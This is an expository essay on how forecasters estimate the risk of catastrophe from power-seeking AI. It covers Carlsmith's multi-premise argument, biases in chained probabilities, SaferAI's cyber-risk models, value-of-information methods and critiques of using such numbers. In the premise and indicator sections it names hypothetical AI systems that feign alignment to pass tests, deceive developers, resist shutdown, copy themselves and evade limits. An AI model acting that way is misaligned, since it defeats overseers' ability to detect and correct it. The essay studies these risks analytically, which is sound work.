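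A change of ten percentage points also affects the result more when it is made to an unlikely step. Raising the second premise from 80% to 90% increases the result to 5.8%, but raising the third from 40% to 50% increases it to 6.4%.

### Which premises people could check in time

Carlsmith chose 2070 partly because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. The first two premises are the easiest to check, since people will probably know whether such systems exist and whether companies are eager to build them. But confirming both would raise his estimate only from 5.1% to 9.9%, and would do little to settle the dispute between the concerned and skeptical groups of 2023, who already agreed that AI would probably surpass people this century.

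The third premise is harder to check. Researchers can test how AI systems behave, but a system pretending to be harmless might pass the tests. The premise also compares the difficulty of two engineering problems. Carlsmith admits that his premises are not precise enough for a prediction market.

If the fourth premise came true, it would be a very clear warning, because a trillion dollars in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Anyone who accepted Carlsmith's probabilities for the remaining premises would then put the risk at 38%. Carlsmith expects smaller failures to come first, but he also describes systems that behave well long after people start using them, because openly seeking power is still too risky. In that case, the fourth and fifth premises could come true almost together, leaving little time to respond.

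Nobody could check the last two premises beforehand. The fifth describes the disaster itself, and no observation can show that a loss of power is permanent. The sixth is mainly a value judgement, and someone who expected the AI systems to create a good future might reject it.

### Steps that depend on one another

Multiplying the six probabilities is valid even if the premises depend on one another, as long as each probability is estimated on the assumption that the earlier premises are true.

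Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and a catastrophe requires three separate failures. Each failure has a 90% chance if control is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. On its own, each failure has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. The correct answer is 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³, or 36.5%. A forecaster who updated properly after each failure would give the three steps 50%, 82% and 89%, because each failure is evidence that control is hard.

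In August 2015 Nate Silver put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination at about 2%, which is roughly what you get from a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. Trump's win doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but a candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance of surviving the fourth should be higher than 50%.

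Dependence between steps can also reduce the risk. A trillion dollars of damage would frighten people, and Carlsmith thinks serious failures would probably lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps bans. He compares this to how nuclear accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in the United States. A forecaster who ignored this reaction would assign too high a probability to the fifth premise.

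### Do long chains give answers that are too low?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for making an outcome look unlikely by listing many stages and giving each a moderate probability. People may be reluctant to say 99% even when they should. If an outcome requires six steps, each with a true conditional probability of 99%, its probability is 94%. A forecaster who gives each step 90% gets 53%. If she splits every step in two and gives each of the twelve 90%, she gets 28%.

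Moving probabilities towards the middle has the opposite effect when the steps are very unlikely, because it raises the overall estimate. Two steps with a 1% chance each give a combined probability of 0.01%, but a forecaster who says 10% for both gets 1%.

The bias also reverses if the chain leads to survival instead of catastrophe. Suppose humanity survives only if six safeguards all work, and each has a 99% chance of working. The risk is then about 6%, but a forecaster who gives each safeguard a 90% chance would estimate it at 47%. Many people who are worried about AI start from survival and ask how many things must go right.

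A chain of steps that covers only one developer can understate the risk, because a disaster may have many chances to happen. If 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of releasing a dangerous system, the chance that at least one would do so would be 64%. But if all 20 relied on the same safety technique, they might succeed or fail together, and the chance could be as low as 5%. Treating the developers as independent would then overstate the risk.

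Carlsmith accepts that his estimate may contain biases like these, but replies that a short argument can hide how many separate things have to happen. Some outcomes do require many conditions, and a weakness in one way of estimating does not show that another is better.

Carlsmith also tried rewriting the argument. A version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, gives 4.6%. If the extra steps had been pulling his answer down, this version should have given a higher figure. Another version, framed around what might prevent the catastrophe at each step, gives about a 95% chance of avoiding it. But he already knew his original answer and was trying to be consistent, so he doubts that the exercise removed much bias. Randomly assigning people to the long or short version would be more informative.

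### Paths missing from the chain

A catastrophe could also happen even if some of the six premises were false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore calls his result a lower bound for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, and says he would probably add a percentage point or two. He leaves out other kinds of AI catastrophe, such as people using AI to do harm.

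If several independent paths could lead to catastrophe with probabilities P₁, P₂ and so on, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)…. Adding four paths with a 2% chance each to the original 5.1% brings the total to 12.5%.

People may underestimate the probability of paths that a diagram leaves out. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start, and asked what share of failures each would account for. People who saw the full diagram attributed an average of 7.8% of failures to the last branch, "all other problems".

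For another group, the researchers removed the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. The first group had given these a total of 39%. Since they now belonged under "all other problems", that branch should have risen to 46.8%, but it rose to only 14%. Experienced mechanics also paid too little attention to what was missing.

This suggests that adding a percentage point or two for missing paths may be too little, though an experiment on car trouble can't show how much to add. The same mistake could also make an estimate too high, because someone looking at a diagram of ways to lose control of AI may forget ways of regaining it that the diagram leaves out.

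### When splitting a question helps

Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong tested a related method in *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994). They collected 1,078 estimates from 280 people on ten problems with known answers, and compared direct estimates with ones made by multiplying estimates of the parts. Splitting the problem improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and people were very uncertain about it. Otherwise, it often made the estimates worse. They had found a similar pattern when they reanalysed two earlier studies, in which splitting helped on nine problems with extreme and uncertain answers but not on six others.

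Splitting an estimate into steps works best when people know more about the parts than about the whole. Someone with no idea how many tyres a country buys each year may know roughly how many cars it has and how long a tyre lasts. The probability of extinction might seem to suit splitting because it is both extreme and uncertain, but nobody has similar knowledge of how often a trillion-dollar AI disaster would lead to the loss of human control.

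Splitting a step further can also make an estimate worse. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, advise against splitting a step when there are data on how often it succeeds but not on the methods used. For instance, records might show how often hackers get into a company's network but not how they do it. Splitting the step gives experts narrower questions, which are easier to answer, but each expert may imagine a different method, and their combined answers may not describe any attack that could really happen.

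### Which average to use

Forecasters are often unsure what probability to give each step. According to a 2022 argument, this uncertainty makes the mean estimate of AI risk misleading. Suppose you choose a value at random from the plausible range for each step, multiply the values, and repeat this thousands of times. Most of the products will be small, because one very low value makes a product small and the other values can't raise it, since none can exceed 100%. A few large products pull up the mean, so on this argument the true risk is probably well below it.

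An uncertain risk can be more likely to fall below its mean estimate than above it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 41%. The median is 1%, but the mean is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%, so the risk is probably lower than the mean.

Someone deciding whether to act should still use the mean. Suppose a regulator approves 1,000 machines, each with an independent 90% chance of being the safer kind and a 10% chance of being the dangerous kind. About nine of the 900 safer machines will fail, along with 41 of the 100 dangerous ones. That makes about 50 failures, which matches the estimate based on the mean. Using the median would give an estimate of ten.

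The spread between the two possibilities matters when people can find out which is true. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk is 41% and a 90% chance that it is 1%, which averages to 5%. A precaution that removes the risk completely and costs 3% as much as the catastrophe is then worth buying. But if a study could first show which possibility was true, people would buy the precaution only if the risk was 41%, and otherwise accept the 1% risk. Their expected cost would fall from 3% of the catastrophe's cost to 0.1 × 3% + 0.9 × 1%, or 1.2%. If everyone already knew the risk was exactly 5%, the study would save nothing.

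Averaging on a logarithmic scale would give about 1.5% in this example. Such an average can be useful for combining several people's estimates of the same number when their errors are independent, but here the 1% and the 41% correspond to two ways the world might be, only one of which is true.

Choosing each step's value separately is also a problem for the 2022 argument. Suppose a pessimist gives all six steps 90% and an optimist gives them all 30%. Their overall estimates are 53% and 0.07%, so someone who thinks each is equally likely to be right should say 27%. Picking one of their two answers at random for each step instead gives a mean of 0.6⁶, or 4.7%, and a median of 2%. That would make sense only if knowing who was right about one step didn't help you guess who was right about the others. But someone who underestimates how hard AI is to control will probably be too optimistic about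 several steps.

If the uncertainties about the steps are independent, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, so these uncertainties do not affect the mean.

### Risk models for AI-assisted hacking

Murray and colleagues avoid this mixing problem by using a single expert's answers for all the steps in each run of a simulation. They developed their method at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, and have mostly tested it on cyberattacks over the next 12 months. Such attacks happen often enough to provide some data.

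The modellers first define a scenario by who attacks, whom they attack and how. The categories they suggest allow 560 combinations, so they choose a few that are realistic and representative. They then divide each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack.

Multiplying the factors gives the expected damage. In an invented example, 50 groups each make four attempts a year, with a 5% chance of success and $2 million of damage per success, so the expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI increased all four factors by 50%, the total would rise about fivefold, to $101 million.

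The modellers use incident reports and past cases to estimate what each factor would be without AI. To estimate what AI adds, they use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They might ask a security specialist how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware if it had an AI system that could reliably solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts then discuss and revise their answers. Finally, a computer repeatedly draws values from the resulting distributions and calculates the damage, producing a range of possible totals.

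In one check, the team secretly falsified three of 12 probabilities, and the reasons given for them, before sending all 12 to an expert reviewer. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the check involved only one reviewer, and the probabilities were for attacks without AI, where there is past experience to draw on.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios. Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for one scenario, and language models prompted to act as experts produced estimates on a larger scale. In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher when attackers used the best AI available at the time than when they used little or none.

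The human experts differed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. They also differed more about more capable AI, which is what people most need to forecast. The experts simulated by language models predicted a smaller increase in risk and were more certain, especially about highly capable AI. Their certainty may be weak evidence that they are right, because language models can share the same errors. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures for now. They published the figures partly so that critics could identify which ones they disagreed with.

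These models can also leave out paths and links between steps. Modellers normally add an allowance for causes they have not thought of, but the SaferAI team set it to zero for simplicity. Murray and colleagues also acknowledge that they do not model how an attack's chance of success is related to the number of people who try it. Suppose there are either 20 attackers with a 2% chance of success each or 80 with an 8% chance each, both cases are equally likely, and each attacker tries once. The expected number of successes is 3.4, the average of 0.4 and 6.4. Multiplying the average number of attackers (50) by the average chance (5%) gives only 2.5.

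The method probably underestimates fat-tailed risks too. The experts' ranges cover uncertainty about the average loss, so they do not cover rare, enormous losses. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling these separately.

### What nobody has validated

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts. Some of the paper's authors had also built the SaferAI models. The paper explains that the usual way to validate a risk model is to compare its predictions with what happened, but people build models of catastrophe to prevent the events that would test them.

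Estimates are hard to validate even for ordinary cyberattacks. Sources disagree widely about the damage, and incident records often don't show whether AI helped. As more attackers use AI, it will also become harder to tell how much damage they would have done without it.

The workshop report says that most current models assume their factors are independent, and that this is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Modelling the connections takes a lot of work, since five factors form ten pairs and ten factors form 45. Jackson and colleagues warn that, with so little data, a more detailed model may look more accurate without being so.

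Modellers can cover only some scenarios, so many of their results may be lower bounds. A lower bound can help a government compare two defences, but it can't show that an AI system is safe enough to release. The workshop participants favoured building several models with different assumptions. Agreement between the models about which defence is better may be useful even when their damage estimates differ, but it is weaker evidence if the modellers all left out the same path.

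Experiments could test some of the steps. In an uplift study, researchers measure how much better people do at a task, such as hacking, when they have access to an AI system. Modellers who had predicted that AI would raise novices' success rate from 5% to 10% could compare their prediction with the results. A randomised trial would need about 435 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

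Similar experiments can test only part of the argument about power-seeking AI. Researchers can study whether AI systems seek power in controlled settings, which is relevant to the third premise. But they can't run repeated trials to measure how often humanity regains control after AI causes a trillion dollars of damage.

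## Finding early events that bear on a distant catastrophe

Some events in the next few years should change people's estimates of the risk from AI, and forecasters need a way to choose which ones to watch.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a worried forecaster who puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%. She sees a 20% chance of a certain early event. If it happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it will rise to 29.7%. Weighted by their chances, the two new estimates average 25% (0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7%). They have to average to her current estimate, because if she expected to end up higher or lower, she should change her estimate now.

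The value of information is how much a forecaster expects the answer to a question to change her estimate. The first step is to measure the size of a change from q to p:

K(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is also the improvement in logarithmic score that someone who now believes p would expect from reporting p instead of q. If U is the catastrophe and C is the early event, then

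value of information = P(C) × K(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(¬C) × K(P(U | ¬C), P(U)).

In the example, this is 0.2 × 0.123 + 0.8 × 0.0057, or 0.029. The most informative question possible would reveal whether the catastrophe will happen. Its value is the entropy, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is 0.562 when p is 25%. Learning whether the early event happens therefore provides about 5% of the maximum value. Her estimate would move by 19 percentage points if the event happened, but that is unlikely, and she would still be unsure about the catastrophe either way.

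Dividing the value of information by its maximum lets us compare people who start from very different estimates. A second forecaster in the same report puts the risk at 1%. An event with a 20% chance would raise his estimate to 3.37%, and its absence would lower it to 0.41%. The value of information is only 0.005, but that is about 9% of his maximum, which is low because he has less uncertainty to remove.

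A forecasting question has a high value of information only if the event it asks about would greatly change the estimated risk of catastrophe and has a reasonable chance of happening. Rosenberg and colleagues use the term "red flags" for events that would greatly change that estimate but are very unlikely. Questions about red flags score poorly, though a government might still want to watch for the events themselves.

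### Questions from expert interviews

For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each, to find informative questions. Each person first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then named an event, at least 10% likely, that would greatly raise their estimate if it happened by 2030, and usually did the same for 2050 and 2070. A conditional tree is a diagram of these answers. Every event has a "yes" branch and a "no" branch, and each path ends in a revised probability of extinction.

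The researchers turned the interviews into 75 questions. Eight forecasters, seven of them official superforecasters, rated the questions at about one a minute. They then spent about 20 minutes each on a smaller set, which eventually included 13 of the new questions and ten popular ones from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. One of the popular questions was whether AI would be able to make a high-quality film on request by 2028.

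The new questions that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). For later dates the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant. Popular questions are a fairly low standard, because people choose them for being interesting in themselves rather than for what they reveal about extinction. Even the best question overall scored only 6.34% of the maximum. That question was whether, by 2050, AI systems would kill more than a million people without anyone intending it and the world would then fail to reduce the risk of a repeat.

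With so few forecasters, one person can determine a question's score. The best 2030 question asked whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of things like bank accounts, elections or travel. Its score averaged 3.55%, but one forecaster's score was 25%. She gave the event a 0.5% chance and said it would raise her estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10%, so it accounted for half of her original estimate (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%). If the event did not happen, which she thought 99.5% likely, her estimate would fall only to 0.05%. Without her answer, the question would average about 0.5%, and the new questions' advantage would shrink from ninefold to about sixfold.

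The forecasters' ratings also changed a great deal between the two rounds. In the quick round two months earlier, the same forecaster's score for this question was 1.8%. Across all the 2030 questions, ratings in the two rounds were almost uncorrelated (a correlation of 0.03). Every forecaster initially gave zero value to a question about revenue from deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, but it ranked second among the 2030 questions in the longer survey. People probably give better answers in 20 minutes than in one, but nobody repeated the longer survey to check whether its answers were stable.

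Eleven experts who were worried about AI rated many of the same questions, with four to six answering each one. They expected to learn much more from questions resolving after 2030, which scored an average of 5.9% of the maximum, than from those resolving by 2030, which averaged 0.63%. Their highest-scoring question, at 14.7%, would resolve too late to settle the dispute early. It asked whether the world would still have no AI by 2070 that was both highly capable and, in experts' judgement, safely aligned with what people want.

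The researchers may have set aside better early questions than the ones they used. To save the experts' time, they had asked colleagues who knew the experts' views well to help pick the most promising questions. But when the experts rated the 2030 questions themselves, one chosen at random from the bottom half of the initial rankings came second.

### Narrowing a disagreement

A question can be informative for two people without bringing them any closer. The value of discrimination is how much two forecasters' disagreement should shrink, on average, once they know the answer. If their probabilities are a and b, McCaslin and colleagues measure the disagreement in both directions:

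D = K(a, b) + K(b, a).

For a yes-or-no event, this simplifies to the difference between the two probabilities multiplied by the difference between the logarithms of their odds. The value of discrimination is D today minus the expected value of D once it is known whether the early event happened. The two people may disagree about how likely the early event is, so the calculation uses the geometric mean of their odds.

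Imagine that Fiona and George disagree as follows:

| | Fiona | George | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the early event | 50% | 10% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 25% | 1% | 24 points |
| Risk if the event happens | 30% | 5.5% | 24.5 points |
| Risk if it does not | 20% | 0.5% | 19.5 points |

Their odds on the early event are 1 to 1 and 1 to 9. The geometric mean is 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. The expected gap is therefore 0.25 × 24.5 + 0.75 × 19.5, or about 20.8 points. D falls from 0.84 to an expected 0.69, so the question should remove about 17% of the disagreement.

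The gap in percentage points shrinks only because Fiona and George disagree about how likely the early event is. Suppose George also gave it a 50% chance, and would put the risk at 1.5% if it happened and 0.5% if it did not. The gap would then be either 28.5 or 19.5 points, which averages to the original 24, because each person's possible new estimates must average to their current one. If two people agree on the chance of an early event, they can't expect that learning whether it happened will narrow the gap on average.

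In the 2023 study of AI risk, the participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible indicators, and the participants forecast 33 of them. One of the best for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of one skeptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between their estimates of the risk from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. If evaluators found nothing, the concerned group would worry less, because AI would have improved for years without developing these abilities. The skeptics said a real demonstration would change their minds.

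A single question that settled the whole dispute would have to be very unusual, because the two forecasters would have to disagree about the early event by at least as large a factor as they do about the catastrophe. Suppose an event would bring both the 20% and the 0.12% estimate to 50% if it happened and to zero if it did not. The concerned forecaster must then give the event a 40% chance and the skeptic 0.24%, which differ by a factor of 167, just as their estimates of the catastrophe do. With other final estimates the factor could be larger, but never smaller.

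The experts and superforecasters in *Conditional Trees* disagreed far less about early events than about extinction. Their average estimates of extinction, 16.8% and 0.25%, differed by a factor of 67. On the 13 questions that both groups answered, their average probabilities differed by at most a factor of about 2.3.

A skeptic's low estimate also limits how often she should expect to change her mind. If her estimate is 0.12%, the chance that new evidence will raise it to 1% can't be more than 12%, because 12% × 1% accounts for all of the 0.12%. The chance that it will reach 20% can't be more than 0.6%. A large drop in the concerned forecaster's estimate can be much more likely.

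### Several indicators together

Several indicators could do more than one. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening if the world is heading for an AI catastrophe and a 20% chance if it is not. Seeing it multiplies the odds of catastrophe by three, and its absence halves them. If five such events are independent in both kinds of world, and both forecasters interpret them in the same way, their estimates change like this:

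| What happens | Starting from 20% | Starting from 0.12% |
|---|---|---|
| One event happens | 43% | 0.36% |
| All five happen | 98% | 23% |
| One event does not happen | 11% | 0.06% |
| None of the five happens | 0.8% | 0.004% |

The skeptic would become about as worried as the concerned forecaster was at the start if all five warning signs appeared. If none appeared, their estimates would differ by less than one percentage point, though the ratio between them would be slightly larger than before.

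Correlation can remove most of this benefit. If the five events always happened together, seeing all of them would be no more informative than seeing one, and the first row would apply instead of the second. Deception, hacking and resistance to shutdown could all come from the same flaw in how companies train their systems, in which case headlines about all three might amount to one piece of evidence.

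Two indicators can also be more informative together than separately. Very capable AI combined with a lack of progress on safety would be much worse than either alone. Capable AI may not be alarming if researchers know how to make it safe, and a lack of progress on safety may not matter if AI stays weak. The people interviewed for *Conditional Trees* often thought this way. Ten of the 25 questions about alignment combined two themes, and eight of those required both conditions to hold.

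Seven of the superforecasters estimated the risk of extinction for all 16 combinations of answers to four leading questions. Their average estimate before any answers was 0.94%. It would rise to about 10% if all four warning signs appeared and fall to about 0.3% if none did. Even with all four, they would be less worried than the experts already were. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask for forecasts that depended on several answers at once, so the 2023 study can't show how much a set of indicators would have narrowed the disagreement between its two groups.

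### What the leading questions ask

The table below gives the average probability each group assigned to some of the leading events, and each question's share of the maximum information. The researchers did not ask the experts about the million deaths.

| Event | Deadline | Superforecasters' probability | Their score | Experts' probability | Their score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI shuts many people out of money, voting or travel | 2030 | 16% | 3.55% | 37% | 1.26% |
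| An AI system deceives its developers | 2030 | 32% | 0.98% | 66% | 0.85% |
| Experts think extinction-level pathogens are feasible | 2030 | 39% | 1.37% | 25% | 0.18% |
| A developer shuts down an AI after it seeks power | 2050 | 38% | 1.59% | 54% | 3.00% |
| AI kills a million people and the response fails | 2050 | 6% | 6.34% | – | – |
| No capable, aligned AI exists | 2070 | 34% | 0.37% | 46% | 14.71% |

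These short descriptions can be misleading, because the full wording often allows for much less dramatic events. The first question has five conditions, any one of which is enough. One is that AI systems cut off at least 1% of a country's population from all or a significant part of their money for a year. The question includes a comparison with British banks, which froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019–20 on suspicion of financial crime. That is more than one account for every hundred people, though many people have several accounts and a freeze may last less than a year. If banks handed such decisions to software, an overcautious fraud detector could come close to meeting the condition. The interviewee who suggested the event had in mind people losing control of their own lives, followed by an inadequate response, but the final wording does not mention the response.

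The deception question also has a low threshold. It resolves as yes if a leading AI company publicly reports that one of its most advanced systems behaved deceptively, even if nobody was harmed and the behaviour occurred in a test the company designed to provoke it. It also resolves as yes if an official inquiry concludes that a system "may have acted" deceptively.

The condition in the power-seeking question is met if a developer tries to disable an AI system that cost at least $5 million after the system does any one of seven things on its own. These include hacking, taking control of a bank account, manipulating people, and evading its developer's attempts to limit it. A company that switched off such a system for breaking into someone else's computers would meet the condition, whether the system was seeking power or only carrying out a badly designed task.

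Defining an event broadly makes it more likely to occur, which can raise its value of information, but it also lets people imagine different events. Rosenberg and colleagues note that a forecaster who already fears AI may picture a system defying a powerful government, while a skeptic pictures something that only technically meets the definition. If the event occurs, both may then take it as confirming what they expected.

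The pathogen question depends on expert opinion rather than an event. It resolves as yes if, by 2030, at least 60% of a panel of biologists think it is or will be possible within 70 years to create a pathogen that could threaten human extinction, and at least 30% think someone could do it for less than $5 million. This uses one long-range forecast as evidence for another. The question about a million deaths has a similar weakness, because a panel must decide whether the world's response cut the probability of a repeat by at least 10%, and nobody can observe that probability.

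The last question in the table required an AI system to be both capable and aligned. To count as capable, the system must do well on programming problems and on MMLU, a set of exam questions also used in the 2022 tournament. To count as aligned, it must pass the best available tests, and the median safety researcher must be at least 75% confident that it isn't just pretending to be aligned. As AI systems improve at exams and programming, the answer will depend increasingly on what safety researchers believe. The experts took the absence of such a system as a warning, while the superforecasters found it slightly reassuring, perhaps because it could mean that nobody had built highly capable AI.

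The questions about shutouts, deception and power-seeking can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only at the deadline, so the absence of an event by late 2026 is only partial evidence for a "no". Suppose a forecaster in mid-2023 gave an event a 37% chance of happening by the end of 2030, with the same risk in every month. If it had not happened by October 2026, she should lower the chance to about 23%. She should also make only part of the change to her extinction estimate that she had planned for a final "no".

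### Do people change their minds as they said they would?

The value of information depends on forecasters' predictions about their own reactions. McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying the same forecasters again when the first questions resolve in 2030 and comparing their new estimates with the ones they had said they would hold. Until then, evidence on the accuracy of these predictions is limited and indirect.

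Two of the seven superforecasters who worked through the combinations had raised their overall estimates since July 2023, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The other five had not changed theirs. McCaslin and colleagues say the cause could have been events between the surveys or the exercise of thinking through the scenarios. If it was the exercise, asking forecasters about indicators can change the estimates that the indicators are supposed to inform.

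These changes were large for such a short period. A forecaster at 0.1% should expect at most a 25% chance of ever reaching 0.4%, and one at 1% should expect at most about a 24% chance of ever reaching 4.2%. If all seven forecasters had been at that limit, fewer than two, on average, would have made such a jump by 2100, but two did so in less than a year. With only seven people, all following the same news, this could easily be chance, but it may mean that some had been too confident in their low estimates.

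How forecasters revise their estimates after an event will also depend on details that the question left out, such as how people respond to it. The experts said that their estimate of the probability of extinction would nearly double if AI systems shut people out of money or voting. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary wondered why, since a frightening incident might persuade governments to act. The institute replied that very few experts had answered, and that they might not expect this kind of incident to provoke a useful response. It added that the concerned group in the 2023 study, which included many of the same people, would have lowered its estimate after a series of worsening AI disasters, mostly because of the reaction to them. A forecaster who sees the reaction as well as the event could reasonably revise her estimate in the opposite direction from the one she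 had stated.

One of the most informative questions for both groups in the 2023 study was whether people they agreed with would change their minds about AI. This makes sense if those people would change their minds only because of new evidence. But if everyone waits for the others to change their minds first, a group can hold the same opinion for years while the evidence changes.

Researchers could test stated reactions without waiting until 2030. They could ask people how each possible result of an unpublished AI safety test would change their estimates, then reveal the result and ask for a new estimate straight away. A second group would see the result without first predicting its reaction. If the first group changed its estimates as predicted but the second group reacted differently, the first group might be trying to stay consistent with its earlier answers. The Forecasting Research Institute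 has also run a conditional-tree experiment on baseball games, where the final outcome arrives soon enough to check the whole tree.

### What a correct early forecast leaves untested

A forecaster's estimate of a catastrophe can be divided around an early event:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(¬C) × P(U | ¬C).

Once people know whether the early event happened, they can score P(C), the forecast probability of that event, but not P(U | C) or P(U | ¬C), the probabilities of a catastrophe if the event does or doesn't happen.

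The two groups could still disagree widely after the power-seeking question is resolved. The experts gave it a 54% chance and the superforecasters 38%, so a "yes" would favour the experts' forecast by 1.4 to 1. On average, the experts said a "yes" would multiply their estimate of extinction by 1.4, and the superforecasters said 2.4. Applying these multipliers to each group's average estimate gives roughly 24% for the experts and 0.6% for the superforecasters, still about 40 times apart. The experts might also have given the higher probability for a reason unrelated to extinction, such as expecting companies to give AI agents more freedom.

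A record of correct early forecasts is still some reason to trust a person's model of AI. It is stronger evidence if people using rival models would not have made the same forecasts, and if the part of the model behind the forecasts also supports the later steps. Suppose someone uses a theory about how training gives AI systems goals to predict, correctly, that the systems will resist being shut down. That success supports the theory more than correctly extending a trend in test scores would. But the theory may not cover whether people would regain control afterwards.

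Some indicators come closer to testing that later step. One of the 75 questions is whether AI systems used by a large company will cause at least $10 billion of damage or 1,000 deaths, and whether harm of the same kind and size will happen again within five years. If companies and governments prevented a repeat, that would support the skeptics' view that people learn from failures and fix them, while continued harm would support the concerned group's doubts. In either case, though, people would still have been able to repair the damage.

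## When to change incentives instead of refining the estimate

To decide whether to take a precaution, people don't need to know the exact probability of a catastrophe. They only need to know whether it is high enough for the precaution to be worth its cost. If p is the probability of the catastrophe, r is the share of that risk the precaution would remove, L is the loss and C is the cost of the precaution, then it is worth taking when

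p × r × L > C.

A safety measure is worth its cost when the probability of catastrophe is above C/(r × L), where C is the cost of the measure, r is the fraction of the risk it removes, and L is the loss from the catastrophe. Suppose a measure would remove a tenth of the risk and cost 0.05% as much as the catastrophe. The threshold is 0.05% ÷ 0.1, or 0.5%. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 25% should both support the measure, so they can act without settling their dispute. The skeptics and the concerned group of 2023 put the risk at 0.12% and 20%, which are on opposite sides of the threshold, so a better forecast could change the decision.

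Each measure has its own threshold, as these invented examples show:

| Measure | Share of risk removed | Cost as a share of the loss | Threshold | Estimates that justify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory incident reports | 2% | 0.001% | 0.05% | 0.12%, 1%, 20%, 25% |
| The safety measure above | 10% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 1%, 20%, 25% |
| A five-year pause in building larger systems | 50% | 5% | 10% | 20%, 25% |
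| A permanent ban | 90% | 40% | 44% | None of them |

The dispute over whether the risk is 1% or 25% matters a great deal to a decision about the pause, but it makes no difference to a decision about the safety measure. Even if an early event had a high value of information because it cut someone's estimate from 25% to 2%, she should still support the safety measure.

Even when two estimates fall on opposite sides of a threshold, more forecasting may be worth less than it seems. A government that thinks 0.12% and 20% are equally likely to be right should use their average, about 10%, and adopt the safety measure. If 0.12% is right, the measure costs 0.05% of the loss and saves only 0.012%, wasting 0.038%. Because there is an even chance of that, a study that settled the question first would be worth 0.019% of the loss, or about $3 billion for a disaster costing $16 trillion. But no available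 study would settle it. In 2023, even one of the best early indicators could be expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

The share of risk a precaution removes is also a forecast, and a precaution can backfire. Suppose a measure has a 60% chance of reducing the risk by a tenth and a 40% chance of increasing it by a tenth, perhaps by driving research to less careful countries. On average it removes 2% of the risk, so at the same cost, the threshold for adopting it rises from 0.5% to 2.5%. The people who put the risk at 1% and 25% now disagree about whether to adopt it.

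### The case against using the numbers

A government's estimate could exceed the 0.5% threshold even if the government thinks the concerned group is almost certainly wrong. If it gives a 2% chance that the right figure is 20% and a 98% chance that it is 0.12%, its average estimate is 0.52%. A small group with a high estimate could therefore have a large effect on policy.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not use such numbers at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they point out that with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk would seem to justify stopping AI development. They think it very unwise to base such a large decision on a figure with no method behind it.

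A forecaster can sometimes justify a probability by counting similar events, as car insurers do, but AI has never caused anything like human extinction. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how people will govern it. The forecaster therefore has to rely on her own judgement, and a good record of predicting elections is little reason to trust her about extinction.

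Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a habit of exaggerating small risks can't be detected from a forecaster's track record. They imagine two forecasters answering questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know every probability, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that to be 95% sure the better forecaster would score higher, you would need about 100 million forecasts from each with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score. The totals are this high partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, roughly 100,000 would be enough with either score, but that is still far more than anyone could answer carefully.

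Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates are too high, because people who already fear AI are more likely to work on AI safety or take up forecasting. They also doubt that the numbers make policy debates more precise. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would only call someone an optimist if their estimate were about a thousand times lower.

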